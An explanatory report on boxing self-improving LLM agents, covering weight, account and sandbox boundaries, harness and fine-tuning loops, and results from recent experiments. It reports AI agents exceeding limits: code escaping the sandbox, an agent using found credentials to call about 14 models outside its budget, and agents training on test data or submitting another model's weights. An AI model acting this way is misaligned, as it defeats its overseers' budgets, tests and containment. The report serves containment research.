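# Containing a self-improving LLM agent: API access control, weight leakage and the limits of boxing

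## What a self-improving agent is made of and where a boundary can be drawn

A self-improving LLM agent is a software system, built around a large language model, that changes parts of itself and keeps running with the changes. Containing such an agent, which the AI safety literature calls boxing, means restricting what it can reach and what can come out of it. Software engineers already face a simpler version of this problem, since a program that writes and runs its own code can delete files or leak passwords even if it never improves itself.

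A self-improving agent usually has several parts running in different places. The model may run in one company's data centre, the code that steers it on a customer's laptop, and the commands it issues on a server rented from a third party. Anyone who wants to contain the agent therefore first needs to list its parts and who owns each one.

### The parts

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and train it further. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access. An inference API returns a model's outputs over a network without releasing the weights. A fine-tuning API trains a hosted model further on the customer's data and hosts the result, normally also without releasing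 the weights. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves the word "agent" for a system that observes the state of its task, chooses an action, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. The harness is everything around the model that makes this loop possible. AutoGPT, the program that made such loops famous in 2023, was almost entirely a harness. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness into five kinds of part. Tools are operations that the model can request, such as running a command. Context is the text that the harness assembles for a single model call, while memory stores information for later calls to retrieve. Skills are reusable instructions, sometimes with scripts attached, and ordinary program code connects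 the other parts. Some engineers use "scaffold" for what exists before the agent starts and "harness" for what runs afterwards, but according to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), the two overlap in practice.

The agent's code usually runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that is the most common practical form of a box. OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents* describes a sandbox as a Unix-like workspace with its own files, command shell and installed packages, and controlled access to outside systems. A compound agent combines one or more models with a harness, tools and often many parallel copies, and its parts may run on different machines with different owners.

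### One working cycle

Codex CLI is OpenAI's coding agent for the user's own computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the agent's cycle in enough detail to tell which machine runs each step.

Suppose a user asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's documentation. The harness, which runs on the user's computer, sends OpenAI's inference API a request containing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the sandbox's permissions, the current folder and the user's message. On OpenAI's servers, the model produces a response, typically a tool call at this stage, such as a command to display a file. The user's files are still untouched. The harness receives the response and runs the command on the user's machine, inside the sandbox. It then adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to OpenAI. This can repeat for hundreds of tool calls,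 until the model returns a message for the user instead.

Codex sends the conversation history with every request, so it does not rely on OpenAI to store the conversation between requests. Most of what the agent needs to continue is therefore kept on the user's side. The exception is the model's reasoning from earlier steps, which is sent in an encrypted form that only OpenAI's server can decrypt.

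The sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex. Tools that the user attaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services, have to enforce their own limits. Web search comes from OpenAI's API. Even an agent with one user and one model therefore acts from several places under several sets of rules.

### What can change

Ordinary use leaves Codex as it was. A self-improvement loop is a cycle in which an agent proposes a change to itself, tests it, keeps it if it scores better, and runs the next cycle with the changed version. Zhou and colleagues write the agent in round *t* as a pair, $A_t = (M_t, H_t)$, where $M_t$ stands for the models with their weights and $H_t$ for the harness. Leaving out the settings of each function, one round is then

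$$A_{t+1} = R(A_t, F(P(A_t))).$$

Here *P* builds a candidate version from the current one, *F* evaluates the candidate and returns it with feedback, such as a test score, and *R* selects what to keep for the next round. The agent can change its harness or its model. It can also change the procedure that makes the changes, if that procedure is part of its own code.

The harness is the easiest part to change, since it consists of text and code that any agent with a file editor can rewrite. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) introduced a coding agent that rewrites its own code and archives only the versions that compile and can still edit a codebase. Changing the model takes a training run, which requires access to either the weights or a fine-tuning API. In SEAL, one of the methods that Zhou and colleagues review, the model writes its own training material, and its score after training serves as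 the reward for learning to write better material.

The clearest case of a change to the procedure itself is *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a project at Meta. It combined a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites code, into one program, and the meta agent may edit any part of it. The meta agent's opening instruction was to "Modify any part of the codebase". In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, and the parent writes a modified child. The system then tests the child and adds it to the archive if it runs.

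To test whether the rewritten procedure was useful on its own, the researchers froze meta agents that had evolved on paper reviewing and robotics, then had them produce graders for Olympiad mathematics solutions, a task new to them. Starting from the original task agent, the evolved meta agents raised median test accuracy by 0.62 over 50 iterations, while the original meta agent achieved a median gain of zero. Part of that difference came from fixing a formatting problem, because the starting grader scored zero for failing to give its answers in the required format. The original meta agent usually failed to fix even that in 50 attempts. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet did the rewriting and OpenAI's o4-mini did the grading, both with their original weights throughout.

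A self-improvement loop is recursive when an agent's changes also make it better at finding further changes, and *Hyperagents* meets that definition. Whether the loop is bounded depends on how improvement is tested. Chen and colleagues define bounded self-refinement as improvement against a fixed, external evaluator, and open-ended recursive self-improvement as improvement that also modifies its own criteria or machinery and has no fixed external reference point. They classify nearly all of the 1,250 papers as bounded.

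In *Hyperagents*, the agent could edit its own improvement procedure, but not the evaluator, the task data, the underlying models or the number of iterations. It also could not edit the rule for choosing parents, except in one side experiment. Gains levelled off within a few hundred iterations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may explain this, and they do not claim to have shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. Their models date from 2024 and 2025, so the plateau is weak evidence about where a stronger model would stop improving.

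Containment also has to protect the evaluator, because a test stays fixed only while the agent cannot write to it. Zhang and colleagues ran agent-written code in containers (isolated compartments on a shared machine) with a restricted workspace and no general access to outside networks, and withheld the final test tasks from the agents. If an agent had managed to write outside its workspace and reach the evaluator, a bounded loop could have become open-ended without anyone deciding to allow it.

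### Three partial boundaries

No single boundary would have enclosed all of that experiment. The models were outside the containers, controlled by two other companies. The archive of agents, where the improvement had accumulated, was outside those companies' data centres.

Commercial practice is moving further towards separating an agent's parts. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company's engineers first put the harness, sandbox and event log in one container, then separated them. In the single container, code written by Claude ran beside the credentials, so an attacker who could steer Claude could obtain them and start new, unrestricted sessions. The engineers moved the credentials out of the sandbox's reach. Separating the parts also cut the median wait for a first output by about 60%, because the model could start before any container existed. One harness can now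 direct many sandboxes, and many harnesses can run at once and pass sandboxes to one another.

OpenAI recommends a similar split, keeping approvals, billing and audit logs outside any one container. Anthropic's guidance on isolating Claude Code, its coding agent, still includes the older layout, in which the whole harness runs inside a container or virtual machine. This comes closest to the classic picture of a box, but the weights are still outside it.

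What remains is a set of boundaries that each enclose part of the agent:

- The weight boundary surrounds the stored weights. Crossing it means that someone else, or the agent itself, holds a copy and can run and retrain the model without asking the provider.
- The account boundary surrounds the right to call the model or train it through an API. Crossing it means that the agent gets model calls or training runs that nobody granted it, although these still happen on the provider's hardware, where the provider can cut them off.
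- The environment boundary surrounds the place where the agent's code runs. Crossing it means that the code reaches files, credentials or networks that the operator meant to keep from it.

In security, egress is data leaving a protected network, and exfiltration is unauthorised copying of data out of one. Here the data is usually model weights. Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, which copies part of the other's ability without copying its weights.

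A breach at one boundary can open the next, usually through credentials. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* tells developers to keep their main application key out of the environment, because agent-written code can read any key stored there, and to give the sandbox a restricted key that can only connect environments. OpenAI assumes that the agent sees everything inside the environment boundary, so it protects the account boundary separately.

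Anthropic is warier of relying on limited keys. Its engineers object that a narrow permission relies on an assumption about what Claude cannot do with it, and that Claude keeps getting more capable, so they keep access tokens where the sandbox cannot reach them. This is an example of the security mindset, the habit of asking how a system could fail and distrusting any safety argument that rests on untested assumptions. OpenAI gives similar advice for third-party credentials, so the two companies disagree only about whether a weak key inside the sandbox is acceptable.

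### Three deployments that are easy to confuse

Arguments about whether "the agent" could escape often mix up three situations in which different people hold the boundaries.

| | Customer's agent on a public API | Developer's own agent | Agent on downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The provider | The developer | The operator, and anyone else who downloads them |
| Who can cut off the model | The provider | The developer | The operator |
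| Who usually controls the sandbox | The customer | The developer | The operator |
| Where an escape from the sandbox leads | The customer's systems | Systems of the company that holds the weights | The operator's systems |

*Hyperagents* belongs in the first column, even though it comes from Meta, which trains its own models. Its agents used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as a customer would. The provider receives the requests and any tool results the harness sends back, but it cannot directly observe the customer's machine. Hosted services give the provider control over more of the agent, though the sandbox may still belong to the customer. OpenAI offers a version in which it runs the harness itself, and Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a log of every model call, tool call and result that can be used to reconstruct a whole run.

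A developer's own agent works much closer to the weights. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, agents can now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, and in a future stage, "closing the loop", they would build and train their successors. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase. When a developer runs its own agent, the provider and customer are the same company, so the account boundary is only an internal permission. If the agent breaks out of its sandbox, how close it is to the weights depends on how the company has divided up its network.

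When an agent runs on downloaded weights, the first two boundaries no longer contain it. The harness can stay the same, since Codex, for example, works with any model behind a compatible interface, including open models on the user's own hardware (InfoQ, 2026). Changing the configured endpoint can therefore move an agent from the first column of the table to the last while keeping its code, files and visible history. The only boundary left is the one around the environment, which the operator controls and may not want to enforce.

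## How an agent improves itself through an inference API

A customer with an API key, a rented computer and a set of tasks with checkable answers can run a self-improvement loop without ever touching the weights. In the notation of the previous section, the model $M_t$ stays the same in every round and only the harness $H_t$ changes. A common version of the loop looks like this:

```
archive = [(first_agent, score(first_agent, tasks))]

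repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent = choose(archive)                     # usually a high scorer
    logs   = records of parent's failed tasks
    child  = parent.rewrite(parent.code, logs)   # model calls
    if child does not run: skip to the next round
    result = score(child, tasks)                 # many more model calls
    if good_enough(result): add (child, result) to archive

return the best agent in archive
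```

The parent agent sends records of its own failures to the model, and the model proposes a change, such as a tool that edits single lines instead of whole files. The parent writes that change into a copy of its code. The copy then attempts the tasks, and a test program outside the agent counts how many it solved. A copy that scores well enough may become a parent in a later round. The provider receives all of this as requests to read, write and fix code, like those most customers of a coding model send.

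### The argument in 2023

In 2023, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, a similar program, set off an argument on AI safety forums about whether outsiders could start a self-improvement loop. Some writers feared they could. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights private, but anyone with an API key could build a program that called the model repeatedly, stored the results and got better at pursuing a goal. On this view, guarding the model would not help much if the improvement happened in the programs around it.

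By contrast, the forum post *Will GPT-5 be able to self-improve?* predicted that wrappers like AutoGPT would fail, and treated their early failures as almost no evidence about a serious attempt. A serious attempt would come from the model's owner, who has the source code, the weights and millions of dollars to spend. The owner would run prompts over every relevant paper and code repository to collect ideas for better models, test the ideas on toy models and scale up the promising ones. The writer guessed that about 0.1% of the model's suggestions would work, which would be enough if the process could test millions of them.

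Commenters objected on two grounds. One had given the crude approach at least a 10% chance, reasoning that humans owe most of their abilities to tricks they accumulated and passed on, and that a language model with a wrapper script might do the same. Another doubted the tests because, at a success rate of 0.1%, even a slightly unreliable test would pass more failures than successes.

Much of this disagreement arose because the people worried about wrappers had a better harness in mind, while the post described a search for a better model. API access turned out to be enough to improve the harness. By 2025 two research groups had working loops that cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Their main addition to the AutoGPT idea was a scored test at the end of each round.

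### From toy problems to real code

The first step came in the same year as the forum argument. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program that they called an improver. It takes a scoring function $u$, a first solution $s$ and a language model $L$, asks the model for better solutions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since an improver is itself a program, it can also work on its own code:

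$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat u, I_{t-1}, L), \qquad \hat u(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big).$$

Version $t-1$ rewrites itself into version $t$. A version's score $\hat u$ is the average result it achieves when improving solutions to a set $D$ of practice tasks.

The main practice task was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. A hidden rule labels each string according to whether certain bits add up to an odd number. Some of the labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the correct labels of new strings. With GPT-4, average performance on unseen puzzles rose over the first three rounds. GPT-4 proposed several standard search methods for organising its own calls, including genetic algorithms. One improver developed on this puzzle also beat the original on five other problems without further changes. On random logic problems it scored 75.1%, against the original's 21.2%,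 though on a facility-placement problem the difference was only 1.5 points.

Weaker models could not sustain the self-improvement loop. With GPT-3.5, average performance fell, and only three of 25 runs gained 3% or more. Performance also fell with Mixtral, an open-weight model of the time.

The experiments also produced early containment problems. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce the limits on model calls, versions that ignored the limits scored better, so the loop favoured them. A flaw in one scoring function let a program report an accuracy above 1,000%. The researchers also checked 10,000 of GPT-4's proposals for code that would run outside the sandbox and found it in 42 (0.42%). A written warning in the code did not lower the rate.

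In 2025 two groups moved the loop to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects in which hidden tests decide whether a fix works. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) let the best agent so far edit the whole codebase. They ranked agents by test score, which counted for half, and by cost and speed, which counted for a quarter each. The first agent could change a file only by overwriting it, but later versions wrote themselves tools for partial edits and for finding where code is defined. Over 15 rounds, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score on 50 tasks rose from 17% to 53%, for about $7,000 in API fees.

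The code the agent could edit included its own overseer. This separate model process checked every 30 seconds whether the agent had gone off track, and it could cancel the agent's work. An operator who wants such a check to last would have to keep it outside the files the agent can rewrite.

Building only on the top scorer can leave a loop stuck with a design that has no good next step. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dealt with this by keeping every working version and drawing parents at random. The chance of picking agent $i$ is proportional to

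$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is its test score and $n_i$ is the number of working children it already has. The first factor favours high scorers and the second favours agents that the loop has explored less. The final best agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents, so a loop that only ever accepted improvements would have thrown that line away.

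After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agent had learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best one. Zhang and colleagues also ran the loop with the original agent doing all the rewriting, and the gains tapered off quickly. This suggests that the improved versions were better at making further improvements. The comparison is imperfect, because the full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and the restricted one about $10,000.

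### Results from 2026

Newer experiments started from better models and harnesses. In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) built an environment that gives an agent everything it needs for AI research through five services: model training, inference, calls to frontier models, evaluation and sandboxes. The agent works in a small container without a GPU and holds a single key. Before running a request, each service checks the key's permissions and remaining budget with a central authorisation service. For a harness-only experiment, the researchers withdraw the key's access to training and frontier models, so the weights cannot change. This setup is a working example of the account boundary from the previous section.

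In one such experiment, Claude Opus 5 rewrote DeepSeek Harness, an existing agent framework, for an agent running on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B. Opus 5 read the logs of failed runs and found that the agent stopped when an output was cut short, accepted its own claims to have finished, and shut down background programs that a task still needed. Fixing these faults raised the score on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, from 30.34% to 40.82%. The first rewrite produced most of the gain, and later versions scored about the same.

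Here one model improved another model's harness, so this was not strictly self-improvement. Meng and colleagues also leave open whether the improved system would be any better at the next round of research. The early plateau fits a wider pattern in which the first repairs to a weak harness help the most. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that HarnessFix went from 45.3% to 57.3% on SWE-bench Verified, while Live-SWE-agent went from 70.6% to 75.4%. The comparison is rough because the systems differ in more than their starting scores.

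Stronger models still gain from a better harness. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) left the models unchanged and used a fixed procedure to revise an agent's skills and its way of tracking unfinished goals. The procedure kept only revisions that fixed the failed tasks without worsening results on a separate set of tasks. On simulated retail customer service, Claude Opus 5 completed 72.4% of tasks by itself and 87.9% with this system. GPT-5.6 Sol gained slightly more, 17.8 points, and reached 76.1%.

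The loop can also work without a stronger model directing it. *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the same model to do the tasks and to learn from them. The agent worked in a synthetic law firm with 9,288 files, answering questions that required it to find and reconcile evidence across several documents. Copies of the agent attempted training tasks in parallel, diagnosed their failures, and edited a shared store of instructions, skills and memory. They kept an edit only if it fixed failures without breaking tasks that had worked before. The rest of the harness stayed fixed. On 100 unseen test tasks, the share of answers that met every requirement rose from 30% to 55% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 35% to 46% with Qwen3.8-Flash.

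The average share of requirements met per answer rose much less, from 80.0% to 84.1% with the DeepSeek model. Learning had mostly turned nearly correct answers into fully correct ones. That can matter a great deal to a user, but the larger figures make the agent's progress look greater than it was.

These scores do not all measure the same thing, because some loops took their final exam on tasks they had practised on.

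| Experiment | What the loop changed | Final test | Before and after | Were the test tasks new to the loop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robeyns and colleagues | The agent's whole codebase | 50 SWE-bench tasks | 17% → 53% | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | The agent's whole codebase | All of Polyglot | 14.2% → 30.7% | Mostly |
| Meng and colleagues | An existing harness | 89 Terminal-Bench tasks | 30.3% → 40.8% | No |
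| Zhu and colleagues | Instructions, skills and memory | 100 legal tasks | 30% → 55% | Yes |

### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang et al., 2026) tested this directly with six text-based and video games. It ran three kinds of loop on each game: one that edits a playbook of advice, one that edits the harness, and the Hyperagents method from the previous section, which may also edit its own improvement procedure. It then tested each agent at several levels of increasing distance from its training, with 18 pairs of loop and game at each of the first four levels.

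| Level | What the agent faces | How often the agent improved |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | Tasks it has already met | 10 of 18 |
| G1 | New tasks from the same game, equally hard | 16 of 18 |
| G2 | Harder tasks from the same game | 14 of 18 |
| G3 | A different game that needs the same main skill | 9 of 18 |
| G4 | A game that needs a different skill | 5 of 8 (Hyperagents only) |

Agents had little trouble with new tasks of a familiar kind, but on a different game they improved about half the time. Surprisingly, at G0 they often got worse at tasks they had already seen. A change that helps with the current failure can undo an earlier fix, and the loop will not detect this unless it retests earlier tasks.

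Xu and colleagues also examined the 915 changes that survived to the end of the main runs. Of these, 87.9% affected prompts or memory, and 12.1% affected the rest of the harness. None affected the improvement procedure, although the Hyperagents method allowed changes to it. So these loops improved the agent but were not recursive in the sense defined earlier.

That changed when the researchers applied the same method to DeepSeek Harness and explicitly allowed it to evolve its own improver. Between 20.5% and 45.2% of the surviving changes then modified the improver. With a DeepSeek model, the score on a combat game rose from 0.751 to 1.326. A version with a fixed improver reached 1.207, so about four-fifths of the gain did not require recursion. This is weak evidence about recursion in general, because it comes from one game with one score per version. It does suggest that whether a loop becomes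 recursive can depend on a line in its instructions, which the customer writes.

### When most accepted changes are false

A hypothetical example illustrates the 2023 objection about unreliable tests. Suppose that 1 proposal in 1,000 is a real improvement, and that the test passes 90% of real improvements and 1% of other proposals. Out of 100,000 proposals, the test passes 90 of the 100 real improvements and 999 of the other 99,900. The loop therefore accepts 1,089 changes, of which only about 8% are real improvements.

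A second test helps enormously. If the loop tests those 1,089 changes again on fresh tasks, 81 real improvements and about 10 false ones remain, so 89% are now real. After $k$ independent tests, the share is

$$\frac{0.001\times 0.9^k}{0.001\times 0.9^k+0.999\times 0.01^k},$$

which comes to 99.9% for $k=3$. The price is that three tests reject 27 of the 100 real improvements. The extra computing cost is small, because only changes that passed the first test need a second one.

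The calculation assumes that the tests' errors are independent. Running the same tasks again corrects for luck, since a model's answers vary from run to run. But it won't catch a harness that has become too specialised for those tasks, or a bug in the scoring code, because the same change will pass for the same bad reason every time. If many candidates are each tested only once on the same small set, the top scorer is also likely to be one that got lucky.

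Published runs show how large the noise can be. In the experiment by Robeyns and colleagues, the SWE-bench scores in the last four rounds, 12 to 15, were 44%, 27%, 53% and 51%. With 50 tasks, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to about 7 percentage points. The rise from an earlier 17% is too large to be luck, but the exact peak of 53% means little. In an RSIGym run that also involved training, Qwen3.8-27B picked a new version of itself that scored 0.75 on six tasks, up from 0.58. On the full set of 37 tasks, that version scored 0.563, against 0.567 for the original.

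The Darwin Gödel Machine tested new agents in stages. Each agent was first tested on 10 tasks, and those that could still edit code were tested on 50 more. Only agents that scored above 40% and ranked in the archive's top two were tested further, on a total of 200 tasks. This saved money on weak agents and gave the best ones the most reliable scores.

The result also depends on the assumed success rate. If 1 proposal in 10 is a real improvement, 91% of the changes that pass the same single test are real improvements. The 0.1% figure was one writer's guess about GPT-4-era ideas for better models, and harness repairs by a 2026 model are probably far more likely to work. A loop that gets most of its gain from the first rewrite is clearly not failing a thousand times for each success. Better models therefore weaken the 2023 objection, but they do not fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

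### What frozen weights limit

If the weights never change, the model's ability limits both the quality of the changes it proposes and what the finished agent can do with them. GPT-3.5 failed as an improver because the changes it proposed weren't good enough. Robeyns and colleagues ran into the second limit when they tried their loop on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The reasoning model inside the agent, o3-mini, already scored 87% and 79% on these by itself, and the loop added little. The researchers suspect that some of the additions interrupted the model's reasoning, which worked better without them.

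The Terminal-Bench result illustrates what a harness can do within that limit. Before the rewrite, the agent solved 41 of the 89 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 15 of them every time. Afterwards it solved 48 at least once and 26 every time. The new average score of 40.8% was below the 46% of tasks that the old version had solved at least once. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from more consistent success on tasks the model could already solve sometimes.

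An agent with frozen weights can still acquire knowledge. The agent in the law-firm experiment learned where the firm kept its records and which document to trust when two disagreed, and all of this knowledge was stored in text files. Changes of this kind take effect at once. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe harness changes as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model, but less stable.

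The improvements also don't depend on one particular model. Zhang and colleagues tested the harness that had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the original harness. With o3-mini the difference was smaller, 33.0% against 23.0%. A customer can therefore keep an evolved harness and improve its performance by switching to the provider's next model. The customer also keeps the harness if the provider revokes the API key, because the files are on the customer's side.

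### What a loop costs

Testing probably accounts for most of the $22,000 cost of the Darwin Gödel Machine run. The run produced 80 agents, and scoring one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. Scoring all 80 this way would have cost about $28,000, more than the entire run, so eliminating weak agents early saved a good deal of money.

These prices are falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped 13-fold a year. In early 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), puts the average fall at about 47% per quarter since 2023.

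At that rate, a $22,000 loop would cost about $1,700 a year later. The real saving may well be smaller, because Epoch AI measured prices on mathematics, science and games, while a coding agent spends much of its budget rereading long logs and files. Prices also fall more slowly the longer a level of performance has been available, from 66% per quarter when a model first reaches it to 32% two years later, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. At the slower rate, the same loop would cost about $4,700 after a year.

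Cheaper calls let a customer test more proposals or test each one more thoroughly. More thorough testing is the better use of the money when most accepted changes aren't real improvements. Cheaper calls also weaken spending limits as a form of containment, since the same budget buys more rounds every year.

A spending limit works only if the agent cannot get model calls elsewhere. In one RSIGym run, Claude Opus 5 found credentials in its container that the researchers had meant only for running Opus 5 itself and that were billed separately. It used them to send requests, outside its research budget, to about 14 models. A monitoring agent flagged this and the researchers stopped the run, but 15 requests had already succeeded, costing about six cents in total.

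## How an agent changes its own model through a fine-tuning API

An agent that only rewrites its harness will eventually be limited by what its model can do. To improve further, it has to change the model's weights, so the model $M_t$ now changes between rounds as well as the harness $H_t$. If the model runs on another company's servers, the agent has to request a training run from that company. The customer still doesn't receive the weights. The agent uploads a file of examples, waits minutes or hours, and gets back the name of a new model that it can call.

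### The loop in order

Suppose a coding agent tries to make its own model better at fixing bugs. One round has five steps:

1. The agent collects training examples. It can take them from public datasets, ask a stronger model to write them, or attempt practice bugs and record everything it did.
2. It filters the examples with a checker. Here the checker can be each project's own test suite, and the agent keeps only the records that end in a working fix.
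3. It submits a training job, which consists of the remaining examples and a few settings, such as how many times to go through the data and how far each example may move the weights.
4. It tests the returned model against the old one, with the same harness and on bugs that were not in the training file.
5. If the new model does better, the agent enters its name in the harness's configuration, and from then on the agent's own calls go to the new model.

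The last step, switching to the new model, takes almost no effort. In RSIGym, the training service that Meng and colleagues built returns an identifier for each trained model, and the inference service accepts that identifier in an ordinary request as soon as training ends. An agent with write access to its own configuration could therefore replace its model between two requests. The provider sees more of this loop than of a harness loop because the training file has to pass through its servers, where the provider can screen the job.

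### What training does to the weights

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. Each example has a prompt $x$ and a desired answer $y$, which is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

which makes each token of the desired answer more probable given everything before it. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right. If a wrong answer slips past the checker, the model learns it just as thoroughly.

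Reinforcement learning from checked answers needs tasks and a checker but no finished answers. The model attempts each task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more probable. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used version, attempt $j$ with score $r_j$ counts with the weight

$$a_j = \frac{r_j - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

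A success therefore counts for more when the other attempts failed. If every attempt fails, the scores are all equal, the weights are set to zero, and the model learns nothing from the task.

Both methods can update all of the weights, or they can leave those alone and train a low-rank adapter (LoRA). Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. For a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted model uses

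$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. With $d = k = 4{,}096$, the original matrix holds 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter with $r = 16$ holds about 131,000, less than 1% as many. A provider can keep one copy of $W$ for all its customers and a small adapter for each of them. An adapter is also useless by itself, since anyone who copied it would still need $W$ to run the model.

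### SEAL, the early demonstration

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (SEAL), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can learn to write better training material for itself. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, short passages and had it list the implications of each. In the inner loop, they trained an adapter on each list and quizzed the adapted model on the passage without showing it the text. In the outer loop, they trained the model to write more lists like those that had raised quiz scores the most.

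The untrained model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training it on the raw passage raised the score only to 33.5%. Adding the lists that the model wrote before the outer loop raised it to 39.7%, and after two rounds of the outer loop it reached 47.0%. This was slightly higher than the 46.3% achieved with lists written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

In a second experiment, a Llama model with about a billion weights chose its own training settings and ways of varying the examples for visual puzzles. Its success rate rose from 20% before the outer loop to 72.5% afterwards. The 72.5% comes from five attempts at each of eight puzzles, which the researchers had chosen because they knew the model could solve them with the right training setup. With a setup designed by hand, the model solved all eight.

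SEAL was slow because scoring each list meant training and testing a model, which took 30 to 45 seconds. A batch of 50 passages with five lists each would take two or three hours if the runs happened one after another. The method also needs questions with known answers for every passage. When Zweiger and colleagues applied successive updates to the same model, its performance on earlier passages gradually declined. This decline, known as catastrophic forgetting, is a problem for any loop meant to run for many rounds.

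People still wrote the instruction that told the model what kind of notes to make. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) let the model, the newer Qwen3-8B, write that instruction too. When given a record of its best and worst earlier instructions, the model beat one of the human-written instructions, but its best score was 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for the best human-written one. Its ideas also soon became nearly identical. The record helped at first but could speed up this narrowing, because the model kept imitating its past successes.

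### Agents that post-train models

By 2026, researchers were testing whether general-purpose agents could run all of post-training, the stage that turns a base model, which only continues a text, into an assistant that follows instructions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU. It tested every combination of four base models and seven benchmarks. The agents had open weights on their own machine rather than a fine-tuning API, and they built everything else themselves.

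The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' official versions of the models had reached 51.1%. The base models reached 18.1% without further training when the prompt included a few worked examples, so much of the agents' gain may have come from teaching the models what an answer should look like. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% this way and think closing the rest of the gap will be much harder.

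Agents did better when the target was narrow. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling (writing correctly formatted requests to tools), while Google's official version scored 67%. However, the agent was training the model for only one test, while Google was building a general assistant.

Newer agents have closed more of the gap. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score of Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models, from 4.5% to 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the official version. The agent's version did better than the official one on function calling but scored 13.6% on creative writing, against the official version's 49.2%. These figures are for a single base model, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier 23.2%.

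Every agent in *PostTrainBench* relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude agents used GRPO, always as a second stage and on tasks whose answers a program could check. Some agents trained on the test itself. An AI judge flagged 23 such cases in the later runs, 12 of them among the 84 runs of Opus 4.6, which was also the top scorer. Kimi K2.5 abandoned its failed training runs and submitted the developer's finished assistant model instead. In a real self-improvement loop, such shortcuts would produce a high score without making the model better at anything else.

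#### With hosted training

*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the RSIGym group, tested agents on a hosted training service. It gave four agents $500 and 16 hours per run to write training data for Qwen3.5-35B, an open-weight base model. The agents could choose the examples and a few settings, while everything else stayed fixed. Each attempt started again from the original model, so only what the agent had learned about the data carried over.

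Some of the gains were large, such as when Claude Opus 4.8 raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 12% to 46%. In 14 of the 24 combinations of agent and benchmark, a later attempt beat the first one. But agents rarely stopped at their best result. Of the 23 searches that continued past it, 18 ended on a worse result and five matched it. On competition mathematics, however, Claude Sonnet 5 stayed below 15% for eight attempts and then jumped to 55%, so a rule to stop after a few failures would have missed its best model.

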